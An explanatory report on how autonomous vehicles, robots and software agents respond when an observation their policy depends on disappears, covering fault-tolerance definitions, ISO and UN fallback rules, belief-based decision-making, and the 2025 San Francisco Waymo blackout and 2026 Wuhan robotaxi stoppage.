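# How an autonomous system should act when the cue its policy relies on suddenly vanishes

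## What does it mean for a system to lose the cue it acts on?

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, robots and software agents, choose what to do next based on what they observe. Software agents are AI models that carry out tasks in several steps using files, programs and web services. Sometimes an observation that a system depends on disappears during a task. Safety engineers met this problem in railways and aircraft long before driverless cars existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

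A simple example is a self-driving car that reaches an unlit traffic light. Normally, the car stops on red and goes on green. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes, whether programmers wrote that rule or training produced it. The colour of the light is a *cue*, an observation the policy relies on to produce good actions. The policy produces good actions only while the light works and drivers on the other road obey theirs. These conditions are its *preconditions*. When the power fails, they no longer hold, and the car needs a *fallback*, which is what a system does when it can no longer follow its normal policy safely.

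The law gives human drivers a fallback. California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells them to treat a dead light as stop signs in all directions, then go cautiously when it is safe. Under Section 21800 of the state's vehicle code, in the *2024 California Code* (2024), if two vehicles enter from different roads at the same moment, the one on the left gives way, except that a driver on a road ending at the junction gives way to traffic on the through road. Drivers thus use order of arrival and position as cues instead of the light's colour. A train driver, by contrast, treats a dark signal as "danger" and stops.

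### Four ways to lose a cue

A cue is absent when no reading arrives. It is stale when the last reading is still shown after conditions have changed, and wrong when a new reading is false. It is overridden when the reading is correct but something with more authority takes precedence.

| Cue | Driving | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The traffic light is dark | A wrist camera stops delivering images | A web service sends no reply |
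| Stale | A frozen camera image still shows a green light | The arm reaches for the spot where a cup stood before someone moved it | The agent works from a copy of a file that a colleague has since edited |
| Wrong | A faulty controller shows green to both roads | A gyroscope registers a turn that is not happening | A search brings up another customer with the same name |
| Overridden | A police officer waves traffic through a red light | A person changes the instruction while the arm is moving | The user withdraws a permission given earlier |

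Whether a cue is absent or stale can affect how a robot moves. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, they either replaced one camera's image with a black frame or kept repeating the frame from the moment the fault began. When one model, GR00T, lost its wrist camera at the start, it succeeded in 8% of episodes with a black image and in none with a frozen one, compared with 99% normally. A joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3% of episodes with the black image, but in 82% with the frozen one.

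The frozen image is also harder to detect from the robot's behaviour. For the first 20 steps, about one second, the commands pointed in almost the same direction as they would have with a working wrist camera. By steps 50 to 79, the two directions were almost unrelated. However, when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, the frozen image led to fewer dropped objects than the black one, 4.0% against 6.7% for GR00T. In trials on a real arm, ten per condition, task success followed the same pattern as in simulation, but the arm did not consistently approach its joint limits as it had in simulation.

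A sensor can give a wrong cue while otherwise working normally. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026), a constant error of 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second) in the gyroscope, which measures turning, stopped a four-legged robot from walking in all 16 episodes. A monitor can't reject every odd reading, because real disturbances also produce them. A robot that someone has just shoved is turning, and needs that reading to stay upright. Detecting a wrong cue therefore requires a second source to compare it with, whereas a timer may be enough to detect that a cue has stopped arriving.

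A cue is overridden when a higher-ranking cue conflicts with it. The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) ranks the instructions of officials directing traffic above lights, signs, markings and traffic regulations, and ranks lights above signs that regulate priority. A car that obeys a red light while an officer waves it on makes a mistake even if it perceives the light perfectly, because it lacks either the ranking or the ability to recognise the officer.

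Robots face the same situation when a person changes the instruction partway through a task. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) compared changes made before a task with changes made during it. A revised instruction was the only change that hurt performance more when it came during the task, by 9.4 percentage points over 230 cases. The effect appears only when the results for all policies are pooled, and is not statistically significant for any single policy.

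### What a system can do instead

The mildest response is to carry on with a substitute cue. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for robots that lose a camera partway through a task. The method can predict what the lost camera would have shown, either by extrapolating the motion in that camera's last two frames or by running a learned model of how the scene responds to the robot's actions. If the wrist camera still works, the model also predicts the wrist view, and the method checks that prediction against the real view. A large mismatch suggests that the prediction for the lost camera has drifted too and could mislead the robot. After one failed check, the method stops using the substitute for the rest of the episode, and the robot continues with the views it has left.

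A system can also continue with less speed or scope, as a car engine does in "limp home" mode. Engineers call this graceful degradation when performance falls in steps and the system stays safe at each one. A software agent with less scope might still read files but no longer change them.

A system that loses its cue can ask a person what to do, but this works only if someone answers in time for the answer to be useful. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes robotaxis that treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but occasionally request a confirmation first. A blackout in San Francisco overloaded this arrangement in December 2025.

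A system that loses its cue can stop, and autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to do so when unsure, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025). The right way to stop depends on the situation. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a definition from the British standards body, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) may do best to halt on the spot.

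A system that loses its cue can also undo what it has done. An aircraft can break off a landing and climb away, and an agent can restore a file from an earlier copy. But many actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, notes that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot where its original plan can't continue.

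The way a cue is lost narrows what the system should do next. If the cue is absent, the system can look for a substitute, but if it is stale, the system should first check it again. A wrong cue has to be discarded, which may leave the system no better off than if the cue were absent. When a higher authority overrides the cue, the system often already knows the right action because the authority has just given it. For example, a car that an officer waves through a red light should go, because stopping over the conflict between the two signals would disobey the officer.

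### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Engineers sort designs by what happens after a fault. In a *fail-safe* design, the system stops performing its function and settles into a safe condition. In old railway signals, for example, the arm returned to "danger" if the cable holding it at "clear" snapped. In a *fail-operational* design, the system must keep performing its function because it has no safe condition without it. For example, an aircraft a few metres above the runway can't safely switch off its guidance.

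Writers on automated driving have used fault tolerance terms loosely, so Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) proposed exact definitions in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. They call a state safe if the system poses no unreasonable risk in it, and then ask what the system can still do in that state.

- *Fail-operational*: it still provides its function, at full performance or better.
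- *Fail-degraded*: it still provides its function, but below full performance.
- *Fail-safe*: it ceases its function and moves to a well-defined safe condition.
- *Fail-unsafe*: it cannot maintain a safe state.

Their example is an electronic steering system with two motors. If motor A shuts down after a fault and exerts no force, it is fail-safe. If motor B alone can then supply all the steering force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply less than that but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. A fail-safe part can therefore belong to a system that keeps operating. The labels also apply to particular combinations of faults, so a single combination that the designers did not cover invalidates a label given to the whole system.

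Timing can decide which design applies, because the same fault can call for opposite responses a few seconds apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems* defines an "alert height" for landings in very poor visibility. If a redundant part of the landing system fails above that height, the crew abandons the approach. Below it, a fail-operational system must be able to complete the landing despite the failure of any single component.

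These definitions only partly fit a dark traffic light. Stolte and colleagues assume that the specification is already adequate and consider faults in the vehicle's own electronics. At a dark light, every part of the car may be working. The failure is in the traffic signal, which the car's policy relies on but a self-test of the car's hardware cannot check.

### Why a learned policy is harder than a written one

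California's rule for dead traffic signals begins by stating that it applies when the signals are inoperative. A programmer can turn that condition into a check, and a reviewer can see whether the check is missing. If a policy is learned from examples in which the camera always worked, it depends on a working camera, but no line of code records that dependence. When the camera fails, the policy still maps whatever input it receives to an action, and nothing forces it to behave differently.

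Experimenters can uncover such hidden preconditions by removing cues. Suh and colleagues deleted parts of the robot from the simulated camera images while leaving the physical robot intact, using models that received no data about the robot's own position. When the gripper's fingers vanished from the wrist view, success fell to 25.3% for one model and 12.7% for the other. Removing the same fingers from the wider scene view made little difference. The policies needed to see the fingers in the wrist view, a requirement nobody had written down. Training can also tie a policy to cues that only happened to accompany the right action.

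A learned policy may keep acting confidently after a condition it depends on no longer holds. When the robot's wrist camera froze, its commands stayed nearly normal for the first second and gave no sign that the image was out of date.

### A choice that rests on a belief

In symbols, the policy is a function π that turns an observation *o* into an action *a*:

*a* = π(*o*), where *o* = (*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ).

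Now suppose the component *o*ₖ disappears. The formula can't be evaluated without a value in its place. A black frame or the last known value can serve, but nothing in the input then marks it as a substitute. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by giving the policy a flag for each group of cameras, set to 1 if the group's images are available and 0 if not. The flag shows that images are missing, but it can't restore the information they would have carried.

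The system must then act on a belief, which assigns a probability *b*(*x*) to each possible state *x* of whatever the cue indicated, given the remaining observations and what came before the cue vanished. If *U*(*a*, *x*) is the value of taking action *a* when the state is *x*, a sensible choice is the action with the highest expected value, Σ *b*(*x*) *U*(*a*, *x*).

Suppose dirt blocks a car's view of a working light, and the car assigns a 90% probability to green. Suppose also that crossing on green is worth 1, crossing on red is worth −100, and waiting is worth 0. A system that assumes the most likely colour would cross, but the expected value of crossing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, so the car should wait. With these values, crossing is the better choice only when the probability of green exceeds about 99%. If the light is out, guessing its colour is useless because other drivers can't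 see it either. The car instead has to estimate whether the cross traffic will stop, which the colour used to guarantee.

Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the system never sees the full state of the world and acts on a belief about it inferred from observations. *MEMBOT* (2025) applies the idea to robots whose sensors cut out intermittently, and separates the part that maintains the belief from the part that chooses actions. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calculates how far observations may depart from the assumed model before a given policy's value drops below a set threshold. The worst-case value never rises as the permitted departure grows, so a computer can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

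A system can also form a false belief by assuming that what it expected to happen did happen. For example, a robot may close its gripper on a cup and record "cup held" even though the cup has slipped. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) warns that an unchecked expectation like this could distort every later decision. It recommends looking again only at the changes that later steps depend on, and weighing the effort of looking against the consequences of acting without the evidence.

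A system that loses a cue must therefore do three things. It must notice the loss, which is hardest when a stale or wrong reading still looks ordinary. It must choose a response that suits both the kind of loss and the place where it happens. Finally, it must carry out that response in time, while the vehicle or robot arm is still moving. The Vienna convention allows for this time limit, since the meaning it recommends for an officer's raised arm exempts drivers who can no longer stop safely.

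## What do driving rules require when an automated vehicle cannot continue?

When an automated vehicle can't continue, driving rules generally require it to hand over to a person or stop. They cover how it should stop in more detail than when it should decide to, so manufacturers still decide much of what happens when a cue disappears.

Manufacturers design an automated driving system for particular roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, which make up its *operational design domain*. If the vehicle leaves that domain or an important part fails, it may have to perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a stable, stopped state called a *minimal risk condition*.

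### Who performs the fallback

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in its J3016 standard. According to a summary from the US Senate Commerce Committee, Level 2 systems need constant human supervision, and only vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 have an automated driving system.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who performs the fallback. At Level 3, a human user must take over when the system prompts them. At Levels 4 and 5, the vehicle itself must reach a minimal risk condition, even if nobody responds. If a traffic light goes dark, a Level 3 car can prompt the person in the driver's seat to negotiate the junction, but an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to take over.

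A Level 4 label is therefore a claim about what the vehicle can do when something goes wrong, which a police officer can't check by looking at the car. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) asked for testable criteria to separate Level 3 from Level 4, including what each must do in a fallback. It also suggested a global registry of each system's level that police could consult.

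### What the ISO standard covers

The standard ISO 23793-1, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), sets minimum requirements for minimal risk manoeuvres in light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It classifies the manoeuvres by type:

- *Straight stop* (type 1): the vehicle brakes to a halt on a straight path.
- *In-lane stop* (type 2): the vehicle keeps to its lane as it brakes, even round a bend.
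- *Road shoulder stop* (type 3): the vehicle leaves the traffic lane and halts at the side of the road.

Part 1 has detailed requirements only for straight and in-lane stops, the two simplest types. ISO registered Part 2, on shoulder stops, as a new project in August 2024.

Stopping in a safer place usually requires more working equipment. A vehicle can brake in a straight line with very little information about the road. To stay in its lane, it needs information about where the lane goes, and to reach the shoulder, it must also detect that the shoulder exists and is empty. The fault that makes a stop necessary may therefore prevent the vehicle from reaching the best place to stop. The final draft of Part 1 has a section on changing from one type of stop to another. A car heading for the shoulder might need to do this if it loses the camera on that side and must stop in its lane instead.

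For both simple types, the control requirements in the ISO draft cover the vehicle's speed, what it must be able to detect, its acceleration and steering, and where it stops. The general requirements cover braking, avoiding collisions on the way to a stop, holding the vehicle still afterwards and resuming the journey. The draft includes two tests, one of the basic manoeuvre and one of a human taking over.

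The requirements apply from the moment the manoeuvre begins. ISO excludes methods for detecting failures and the process of deciding to start a manoeuvre, because so many events can lead to one and the industry has not agreed how to classify them. The planned Part 2 has the same exclusion.

Each manufacturer must therefore decide which losses matter, how sure the system must be that one has occurred, and how long the vehicle may keep driving until then. Suppose a camera freezes in each of two cars travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second. One car detects the fault after half a second and the other after three seconds, so the second travels 75 metres further on an outdated image before it begins to brake. If both then stop equally well, a test that starts with the manoeuvre gives them the same result.

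The manufacturer also decides whether the vehicle should stop when it loses a cue. At a dark traffic light, one company's car might treat the junction as a four-way stop and drive on, while another's might begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. The standard would apply only to the second car, and only after its system had selected that manoeuvre.

### A fixed sequence for lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives within its lane while the person at the wheel stays available to take over. To hand back control, the system must signal the driver and keep driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond within a set time, the car must turn on its hazard lights and slow to a stop, braking no harder than the regulation allows.

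If the failure is severe, the car may begin to stop without the usual wait. Waiting gives a distracted driver time to look up and understand the road, but it helps only if the car can still drive safely in those seconds, which a car losing its steering may not be able to do.

An inspector can check a sequence like this by timing the wait, measuring the braking and watching for the lights. The sequence suits a narrow function in which the car is already in a lane and can slow down there. City driving is harder to reduce to one sequence, because the loss may come in the middle of a junction or on tram tracks, where stopping in the lane creates a new danger.

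### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Because countries belong to different treaties, the rules come in two texts with closely matching technical requirements.

| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Draft UN Regulation No. 185 |
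|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| How it works | Each country decides how much to put into its own law | Authorities approve types of vehicle and recognise each other's approvals |
| Status in early December 2026 | Established in June 2026 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |

Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July 2026, the parties to the 1958 Agreement have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and take effect on the same day. It will not apply to a country that has objected or has announced that it won't apply it from that date. An earlier UN News report, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, gave about a month until the rules took effect, which can't be right for Regulation No. 185.

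The global regulation has passed its vote but does not bind manufacturers directly. Each country that signed the 1998 Agreement is expected to begin bringing some or all of the text into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing. The United States voted for the regulation, but in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley says it thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the text into US rules.

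#### When the vehicle must fall back

Both texts require automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also require the vehicle to fall back to a stopped state in certain situations. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a UK paper that lists five: a collision, a fault, a remote command that disables the system, an exit from the operational design domain, and a failed handover to the user.

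The UN texts distinguish features by whether they rely on a fallback user, not by SAE level. Draft guidance had suggested that features without such a user could meet a lower standard when stopping. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records SAE's objection that, after leaving the domain, a vehicle of either kind must aim to stop in a safe location and obey the traffic rules.

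The vehicle must also avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. In April 2026 the UK proposed a change to the draft guidance on this duty. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, the new wording would clarify that the duty allows ordinary interactions that make other drivers adjust their speed, such as joining from a slip road, slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. The duty is harder to apply to a fallback. One car that stops in its lane after losing a sensor may be behaving reasonably, but if dozens of robotaxis do the same in one district during a power cut, they can block the district even though each had a good reason to stop.

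An automated vehicle must also respond to instructions from police and other officials. Draft guidance does not require the driving software to follow these instructions itself. If the vehicle has a fallback user, it may hand over to that person. Otherwise, the manufacturer may use remote staff or let the officer drive the vehicle.

After a collision, the vehicle must stay where it is unless an official directs it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles in the United States, objected that an official may not get there soon. Emergency response times vary widely across the country, and a damaged car in a fast lane may be a hazard until someone arrives.

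#### When the user does not take over

The rules on handing control to a person are still changing. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Under these, the system would signal the handover with a light and with sound or vibration, and would strengthen the warning if the user did not re-engage. It would also suspend activities that the car offers only during automated driving, such as watching a film on its screen, but music and navigation could continue.

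The system would then gradually reduce its own control as the user took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle became unsafe. To count as ready, the user would have to be in a position to operate the controls, look at the relevant parts of the road and mirrors, and respond appropriately to the handover. If time ran out first, the vehicle would stop. If there was too little time to begin with, it would stop without attempting a handover.

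Without that last amendment, a system that lost its cue two seconds before a junction could comply by passing control to someone who had no time to understand the situation. The amendments still depend on the car assessing its user correctly. In February 2026, the Alliance pointed out that the draft global regulation required the system to assess whether the user was "awake" and "correctly seated" without defining either term clearly enough. The Alliance also noted that driver-monitoring cameras can be less reliable in poor lighting or when the user wears glasses.

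A vehicle without a fallback user may depend on remote staff instead. The UK has suggested possible new requirements for what the vehicle should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Its proposed categories distinguish remote assistance, where someone gives information to a vehicle that keeps driving itself, from remote driving, where a person elsewhere takes over.

### "Mitigated" risk and where a vehicle may stop

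The UN texts of 2026 use *mitigated risk condition* where J3016 and ISO use "minimal risk condition". In May 2026 the drafters also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" describes a car stopped in a live traffic lane better than "minimal" does, because it implies only that the vehicle has reduced the risk, not that it has found the safest state available.

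GlobalAutoRegs' draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes how a fallback should end. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and it may have its hazard lights on. It may stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway before stopping, or drive to the nearest parking space. The rules state when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how to get there or which of these places to choose.

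This freedom is useful because faults differ so much. A car that has lost a spare sensor can probably reach a parking space, while one that has lost all its cameras should not try. But it also lets manufacturers program an in-lane stop for nearly every fault, since that is the simplest to build. In September 2026 Canada proposed requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach one, so the requirement would also cover the choice of where to stop.

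The reporting rules do little to discourage a vehicle from stopping in an unsafe place. Manufacturers must report cases where a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that this excludes a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place, and it doesn't require a report in this category if the stopped vehicle then comes into conflict with other traffic.

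A car that stops just beyond a blind bend therefore counts as a success under this rule. If another vehicle hits it, the collision may have to be reported under other provisions, but a near miss may go unrecorded. In July 2026 the experts drafting the guidance removed a passage about the choice of stopping place. They left the question of what to do when that choice contributes to a collision for the next phase of work. They also added that manufacturers should report, for example, a vehicle's failure to reach a safe state in the way its manufacturer has defined.

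The guidance, which the UN forum may adopt in March 2027, adds no obligations. A new working group will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to draft changes to the two regulations. A UK paper already lists open questions for the group, including how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk and what the vehicle must do after reaching one.

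### Outcome-based rules and fixed tests

The UN framework relies heavily on the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is free from unreasonable risk. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its vehicle stops safely if the front camera freezes. It would explain how the vehicle detects the frozen image and stops without that camera, and support this with results from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after release and run an audited safety management system, which covers how the company finds and controls risks.

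Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules depend more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail test methods, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley likewise found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft global regulation.

The main argument for this approach is that nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. ISO left the decision to stop out of its standard for much the same reason. Fixed tests cover only the situations their designers thought to include, and a manufacturer can tune its vehicle to pass those tests. AAMVA supports rules that state what a system must achieve without prescribing its sensors or algorithms. Such rules can also apply to very different designs.

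The main argument against it is that an outcome such as "as safe as a careful driver" is hard to measure. The Alliance supported adopting the global regulation, but objected that nobody can yet quantify how safe a careful driver is and that US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective. It also called the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because sensors can become obscured and vehicles need distance to brake. The regulation requires manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations but does not specify how many scenarios are enough.

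Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, agrees that the human benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria, but differs in wanting independent assessors to judge safety cases. It argues that otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough for public roads, and the safety case becomes a documentation exercise. AAMVA also favours third-party review, approval before release, and public summaries of each safety case.

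The Alliance opposes mandatory review before release in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the UN text envisages, and that long reviews would delay technology that could save lives. It would prefer authorities to audit documents and concentrate on problems that appear after release. The shortage of expertise is a serious objection, since a reviewer who can't follow a safety case delays the release without making the vehicle safer. But the shortage also weakens the Alliance's alternative, because an auditor needs much the same expertise to find a flaw in the same documents once the vehicles are on the road.

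A fixed test works well for checking how a vehicle behaves once it has begun to stop. An inspector can measure how hard it brakes and check whether it stays in its lane and whether a person can take over, and these results mean the same thing for every manufacturer. Whether the vehicle notices that it has to stop depends on its sensors, software and operational design domain, so a safety case can cover far more of this than a standard list of faults.

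Authorities can also test the claims in a safety case themselves. The UN framework allows *confirmatory tests*, in which the assessor chooses the scenarios after studying the manufacturer's system and claims. Draft guidance allows such tests inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it. For instance, an assessor could switch off a traffic light on a test track and see whether the vehicle recognises the change before it reaches the junction. The Alliance complains that the regulation doesn't define the scenarios precisely and that authorities might repeat the manufacturer's own tests. Some uncertainty about the scenarios is useful, though, because it stops manufacturers from preparing a vehicle for one particular test.

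Countries can also combine the approaches. China's representative told UN experts in January 2026 that China was basing its national regulation on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions.

Learned driving policies make a safety case harder to write. Japan has asked the UN group to consider *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. According to Japan's paper, it is difficult to see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour and find the cause of an accident. A manufacturer that doesn't know which cues its model relies on can't easily argue that the vehicle will respond when one is missing.

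Reports from vehicles in use can expose what a safety case missed. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to state whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain, whether a relevant part had failed, whether the system had prompted a person to intervene or begun to stop the vehicle, and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants companies to report the distance driven, since ten failed fallbacks in a thousand miles is a far higher rate than ten in a million. In its January 2026 survey of 2,228 US adults, 89% said companies should have to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety.

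The Alliance warns that the UN reporting rules could duplicate existing US ones and capture trivial events. For example, a minor knock might damage a sensor and leave the car needing a tow. Even if the repair is cheap, a report of that event could help researchers study fallbacks, because it could show how quickly the car detected the loss of a cue in traffic and where it stopped.

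## What has happened when robotaxis fell back in real traffic?

Robotaxis regularly handle missing cues on public roads, but a few cases have gone badly enough to be publicly documented. In San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis had a workable rule for dark traffic lights but still blocked streets because some waited for a person to confirm it. Other robotaxis have stopped together in the middle of a city, pulled over when they should have stayed still, or started moving when they should have kept waiting.

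### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state, later asked Waymo how many of its cars had stopped and why. Waymo (2026) replied in a filing dated 30 January, which gives this order of events:

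- *About noon*: The first traffic signals failed. For several hours, the cars crossed dark junctions without notable problems and continued to carry passengers.
- *About 3 pm*: Waymo began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power.
- *About 5 pm*: Requests for confirmation from remote assistance staff rose well above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
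- *About 5:55 pm*: Waymo suspended its rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them in.
- *The next day*: Service resumed, except in areas that still had no power.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the cars, some of which were already parked out of the way of traffic.

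The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a different figure in its account of a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026. It reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area. The figure evidently refers to stops, which averaged just under two per car. The authority's count of at least 63 manual retrievals does fit Waymo's filing, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

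The number of stops is a poor measure of how badly the cars blocked traffic. Every stop lasted at least two minutes, so the total was at least 53 hours and could be much higher. The commission asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its answer. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Some of the stops also had nothing to do with dark signals. Waymo lists erratic driving by others, congestion and waiting behind another stationary vehicle among the causes. It also points out that nobody can be certain the car needed remote help without an expert review of each stop.

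The most serious harm came from a few cars. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Emergency workers had to move at least two cars themselves. The number of stops is a poor measure of this harm because a car that delays an ambulance counts the same as one that pauses for two minutes on an empty street.

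### How the requests piled up

The cars treated dark signals as four-way stops, which mostly worked. Waymo reported soon afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 that Saturday. But cars sometimes requested confirmation first, and this caused trouble because they stayed where they were until someone answered. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and says it worked well in smaller outages.

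The check is useful because a light that looks dark may be working but hidden from the car, in which case the cross traffic may have a green light and no reason to stop. For a single car, avoiding that mistake is worth a few seconds' wait. But when hundreds of cars request checks at once, each request lengthens the wait for the others.

A made-up example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 20 helpers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. They can keep up with 30 requests a minute, but if 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A car that asks for help at that point waits 15 minutes for the helpers to clear the requests ahead of it.

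In general, if λ requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer μ, where λ is greater than μ, the queue after *t* minutes is

*B*(*t*) = (λ − μ)*t*,

and a new request waits *B*(*t*)/μ minutes. In the example, the wait grows by half a minute for every minute that the overload lasts. The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 20 a minute after the first half-hour, the helpers can reduce the queue by 20 a minute, so they need another half-hour to clear it.

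A real fleet differs from this example because a car that is already waiting is unlikely to send another request. The queue therefore can't grow much beyond the number of cars, but the whole fleet is standing still by the time it gets that long. Stationary cars also add to congestion, which can cause more stops. Waymo says both effects occurred, but the published figures don't show how large either was.

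Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for police, fire and ambulance crews. City officials said that in one case the company took almost an hour to respond. A crew blocked by a robotaxi could therefore be waiting for an answer from Waymo at the same time as the car was.

Hiring more helpers would raise the limit. In the example, 30 could keep up with 60 requests a minute, but most would have little to do on an ordinary day, so a company has a financial reason to employ fewer. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote staff it has per car, or when it would increase its capacity. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how large a surge the company could handle.

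### What Waymo changed

Waymo has made two changes aimed at the queue of requests from its cars. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests they send.

In the invented example, if an alert came after five minutes, 100 requests would be waiting and the delay would be two and a half minutes. The company could then start parking cars while most could still move. Marking the region reduces the number of requests. If it cut them from 60 a minute to 30, the original 20 helpers could keep up.

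Marking the region works because it raises the probability that a light that looks dark is really out. Suppose that on an ordinary day one light in 1,000 is out, and that the car fails to see the lit lamp of a working light once in 1,000 approaches. If a light looks dark, the chance that it is really out is then only about 50%, so asking a person is reasonable. In a district where nine lights in ten have lost power, that chance rises to about 99.99% with the same detection error rate, so the car has far less reason to ask.

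The marked region then becomes another cue that can go out of date. If power returns and nobody removes the mark, a car may be too confident that a light it can't see properly is out. The new alert also covers only dead signals. An earthquake could produce a surge of requests about blocked roads or damaged junctions, and the San Francisco supervisors pressed Waymo to prepare for major emergencies in general.

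Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a form of triage for operational problems. Triage could make a large difference without extra staff. In the example, a car blocking an ambulance would no longer wait behind 600 others, provided somebody knew which car it was.

Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly and improvements were already under way. City officials, however, wanted faster and more reliable communication from the company, and said that moving its cars was not their job. Waymo accepted that it relied too heavily on emergency workers to move them. Its technical explanation is plausible, and its changes fit that explanation. But the 40-minute ambulance delay was a safety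 problem even if every car involved had stopped out of caution, and a regulator would need the figures Waymo withheld to judge whether the changes are enough.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Late on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports that robotaxis had stopped in the middle of roads and couldn't move. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars had stopped. Some were on elevated roads.

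The officer said that the doors could be opened, but that some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported that some passengers had been stuck in the cars for nearly two hours. Passengers in a stopped car can still be in danger if the only way out is across a busy road.

On 1 April, while the cause was still under investigation, police blamed a "system failure". The phrase doesn't specify which system failed, or whether the cars lost the ability to drive or stopped deliberately because they had lost something they relied on, such as a connection to a central service.

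The number of cars points to a common cause. If each of 1,000 robotaxis had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on a given evening, one would break down on average, and 100 breakdowns would be practically impossible. Cars in one fleet can share software, maps, a communications network and remote staff, and a failure in any of these can affect many cars at once. Extra sensors on each car would not help against such a failure, because they protect only against faults in that car.

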